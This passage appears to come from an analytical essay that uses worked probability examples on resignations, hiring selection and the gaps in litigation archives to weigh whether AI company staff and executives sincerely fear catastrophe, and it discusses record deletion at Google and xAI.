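Public resignations alone do little to change the views of the staff who remain. If 500 of a company's 1,000 employees are worried and 25 of them resign with a warning, the worried share of the remaining staff falls only from 50% to about 49%. The share would fall further if many others left quietly for the same reason.

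Hiring can matter much more. Suppose that 20% of the engineers a company might hire are worried about catastrophe, and that a worried engineer is four times as likely as the others to join a company founded to prevent it. Then

worried share of recruits = (0.2 × 4) ÷ (0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1) = 50%

Half the recruits would be worried before they had seen any unreleased models. These numbers are invented, but something similar probably happened in Anthropic's early hiring. The opposite may have happened at Meta, where chief AI scientist Yann LeCun openly dismissed the danger.

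Hiring like this helps explain how a whole company could mean what its leaders say. But it is also a reason not to assume that Anthropic's staff learned their worry from the models, or that people at other companies share it.

### How many people a few warnings represent

Take a company of 1,000 people. Suppose that in one year worried employees resign with a public warning at a rate of 5%, and the others do so at a rate of 0.1%, for reasons such as a grudge or a wish for attention. Then

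expected warnings = worried × 0.05 + others × 0.001

With 100 worried employees, this gives 5 + 0.9, or about 6 warnings. With 500, it gives 25 + 0.5, or about 25. A handful of warnings is therefore consistent with only a minority being worried, since there should be many more if half the staff were.

But this depends on the 5%, which nobody has measured. The table shows what happens if the true rate is 1%.

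| Rate among worried staff | Expected warnings if 100 are worried | Expected warnings if 500 are worried |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.9 | 25.5 |
| 1% | 1.9 | 5.5 |

Suppose six people at a company of 1,000 resign with warnings. If 5% of worried employees resign this way, six resignations are tens of thousands of times as likely with 100 worried employees as with 500. If 1% do, six resignations are more than 15 times as likely with 500 as with 100. Depending on the rate, the same six resignations can therefore be overwhelming evidence that worried employees are a minority or fairly strong evidence that they are half the company.

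At least two people, Mrinank Sharma and Jacob Coxon, left Anthropic with public warnings in 2026, and the company had about 5,300 employees that September. At the example's 0.1% rate, a company of that size would produce about five warnings even if nobody there was worried, so the real rates are probably lower. If half of Anthropic's employees were worried, two warnings would mean that fewer than one worried employee in a thousand left this way that year. If only 5% were worried, it would be fewer than one in a hundred. Both are believable, given how many reasons worried people have to stay. Outsiders can therefore infer almost nothing about how common worry is at Anthropic from the number of warnings.

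### How complete the archives are

Glantz says in *UCSF Makes Internal Firearm Industry Documents Public* that the 10,000 pages of 1994 have grown into a library of 20 million tobacco documents. Settlements with several American states forced the vaping company Juul Labs to make internal documents public too. The same library, the UCSF Industry Documents Library, had 4.9 million of them by early 2026 (Glantz, in *UCSF makes 60,000 more Juul documents public*) and expects to have about 7 million eventually. No AI company has had to release internal documents on a similar scale.

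| Collection | Size | Period or producers covered | Who decided what came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | 20 million documents | Several firms over many decades | Mostly courts and settlements, after removal of privileged papers |
| Juul | 4.9 million documents, with more to come | One firm | Settlements with states |
| ExxonMobil's internal climate papers | 32 in the 2017 study | Exxon and Mobil, 1977–1995 | Journalists and the company |
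| Musk v. Altman | 44 exhibits on Field's list by 30 April 2026 | Mostly OpenAI before 2020 | The two sides' lawyers |

Even the tobacco library has gaps. *"Efforts to Reprioritise the Agenda" in China*, a study of British American Tobacco's lobbying over secondhand smoke, had little access to papers from the company's Chinese subsidiary because the subsidiary was not a defendant. For the same reason, *Transnational Tobacco Company Interests in Smokeless Tobacco in Europe* had no documents from Imperial Tobacco, Japan Tobacco's international arm or Swedish Match. Its researchers found no sign of sustained industry opposition to a 1992 ban on selling snus, a type of oral tobacco. They admitted that the relevant papers might be missing, but thought this unlikely after such an extensive search.

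Nobody can make that argument about AI companies yet. Suppose that executives who privately thought the danger was negligible would have an 80% chance of saying so somewhere in their messages, and that sincere ones would never write such a thing. If a thorough search had a 90% chance of finding the message, failing to find it would favour sincerity by

1 ÷ (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 3.6

If outsiders have seen so little that their chance of finding it is only 2%, the ratio is

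1 ÷ (1 − 0.8 × 0.02) ≈ 1.02

Someone who began 50% confident that the executives were sincere would be about 78% confident after the thorough search, but still close to 50% after the poor one. The figure for OpenAI's early years is somewhere between the two, because Musk's lawyers searched those files. For Anthropic and Google DeepMind, it is closer to 50%.

In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT is an unreasonably dangerous product. *The Case that Will Rewrite AI Laws in Products Liability?* (Austin, 2026) quotes a lawyer who expects them to follow "the tobacco playbook". The cases could bring out more internal documents and reveal a lot about what OpenAI knew of harm to its users. OpenAI's lawyers would probably resist handing over messages about extinction, and they would have a good argument that these were irrelevant.

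Tobacco may also be a misleading standard of comparison. *Who Has Used Internal Company Documents for Biomedical and Public Health Research* found 361 articles published up to April 2011 that used such documents, and 325 of them (90%) used tobacco papers. The tobacco industry's files were open because it had been caught lying, and companies that told the truth about their products are much less likely to have their files collected in a public archive.

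### Writing for a reader in court

In 1963, Addison Yeaman could write that nicotine was addictive with little fear that a stranger would read it. Technology companies have since had decades of lawsuits to learn from. According to the ABA Journal, Google deleted staff chats after 24 hours from 2008 unless someone changed the setting, and continued to do so after it received notice to preserve evidence in an antitrust case. The US Department of Justice (2023) argued that Google should have stopped the deletions in mid-2019. The department said that few employees, if any, had changed the setting, so the company had destroyed chats every day for nearly four years.

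Google also trained its staff in how to write. Its "Communicate with Care" course included the rule "Avoid Communicating When Angry or Tired", according to the law firm Sidley. This is good advice, but it also prevents the sort of message that best shows what someone thinks. In another antitrust case, the government claimed that Google had taught employees to move "hot topics" to the chats that deleted automatically (Edelman (2025), in *Google Discovery Violations in United States v. Google (Ad Tech)*). The company told staff to address emails to a lawyer, mark them as privileged and ask the lawyer a question, according to 404 Media's *Here's 22 Examples of Google Employees Trying to Avoid Creating Evidence*. Judging by the headline, employees don't always follow such advice well, since some wrote down that they were trying to avoid creating evidence.

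Three federal judges have criticised how Google kept its records, according to Legal Dive. One of them, Amit Mehta, imposed no penalty because he could rule against Google without the missing chats, but he warned that a company which leaves preserving records to its employees "does so at its own risk" (PYMNTS). These cases were about competition, and nothing in them suggests anyone was hiding fears about AI. But Google owns DeepMind, and if the same chat setting applied there, many of its researchers' casual remarks from those years are gone.

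The accusations against xAI are more serious but less certain. In a February 2026 brief, OpenAI (2026) cited a sworn statement by xAI's former chief financial officer, who worked there from April to July 2025. He said that senior leaders discussed business almost entirely on Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically, that Musk set his to delete within a week, and that more sensitive messages disappeared sooner. xAI's lawyers answered that they were not aware of any relevant messages of this kind, and OpenAI replied that they could hardly find messages that had already been deleted.

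OpenAI, where the witness now works, is a rival with an interest in the accusation. But in 2022, in a different case, a Delaware court concluded that people holding Musk's messages had probably let relevant Signal conversations auto-delete. If the former finance chief is right, the papers that survive at xAI are a small sample of what its leaders wrote, and the least revealing part of it.

Deletion and caution can remove evidence of either worry or calm, depending on what would hurt the company. A cigarette company's lawyers feared a memo that admitted danger. At a company that already warns of extinction, a memo expressing general worry does little harm and may even help in court. Memos that joke about the warnings, or describe a particular hazard the company kept quiet about, are more damaging. Careful staff will avoid writing either kind, so a recent file full of solemn concern is weaker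 evidence than the same file from 2015 would be.

Prosecutors may now give companies a reason to keep more records. In a memo on 3 December 2026, the US attorney general told prosecutors to consider whether a company's records allow a reliable account of the instructions, decisions and warnings surrounding its use of AI (Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*). The memo creates no new duty to keep records, so a company that doesn't expect to ever face prosecutors can ignore it.

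### Correcting for selection

The most useful missing fact about departures is how many worried people the company employed, including those who stayed. That number is the denominator of the 5% rate assumed in the worked example, and an anonymous survey of all staff could supply it.

Documents need a denominator too. A court or an outside assessor could gather every message at a company that mentions catastrophe and draw 300 at random. If none of them treated the danger as a fiction, a reader could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the whole collection did, because

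0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A random sample of three hundred messages would be better evidence of what is typical than thousands chosen by lawyers, but it would still leave out anything that staff had deleted or said aloud.

A random sample is a poor way to find one decisive message, so investigators should also look where they are most likely to find evidence against each theory. A researcher who looks only for papers that fit one theory will find some in any large archive. Someone who thinks the warnings are a sales pitch should read the private notes of senior people who had just seen a bad test result, and someone who thinks the executives are sincere should read what the publicity staff wrote while planning a speech about extinction. Edits to drafts of that speech would also test Coxon's claim that executives understate their fears.

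Comparing what the same person said at different times removes much of the distortion caused by hiring and departures. For example, Coxon's messages from before he decided to resign would help show whether he was already as worried as his posts in September 2026 suggest. If he was less worried then, that would not prove he later exaggerated, since the models also changed, but the timing of the change in his views might show what prompted it.

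People usually write more candidly before a dispute because they aren't yet writing for a judge. But this early evidence is easier to lose, since a company generally has to stop deleting relevant messages only once it expects a lawsuit. It can also be out of date. A frank message from early 2022, before ChatGPT made these companies famous, would be good evidence of what its writer believed then, but that writer had not yet seen the models that worried people in 2026.
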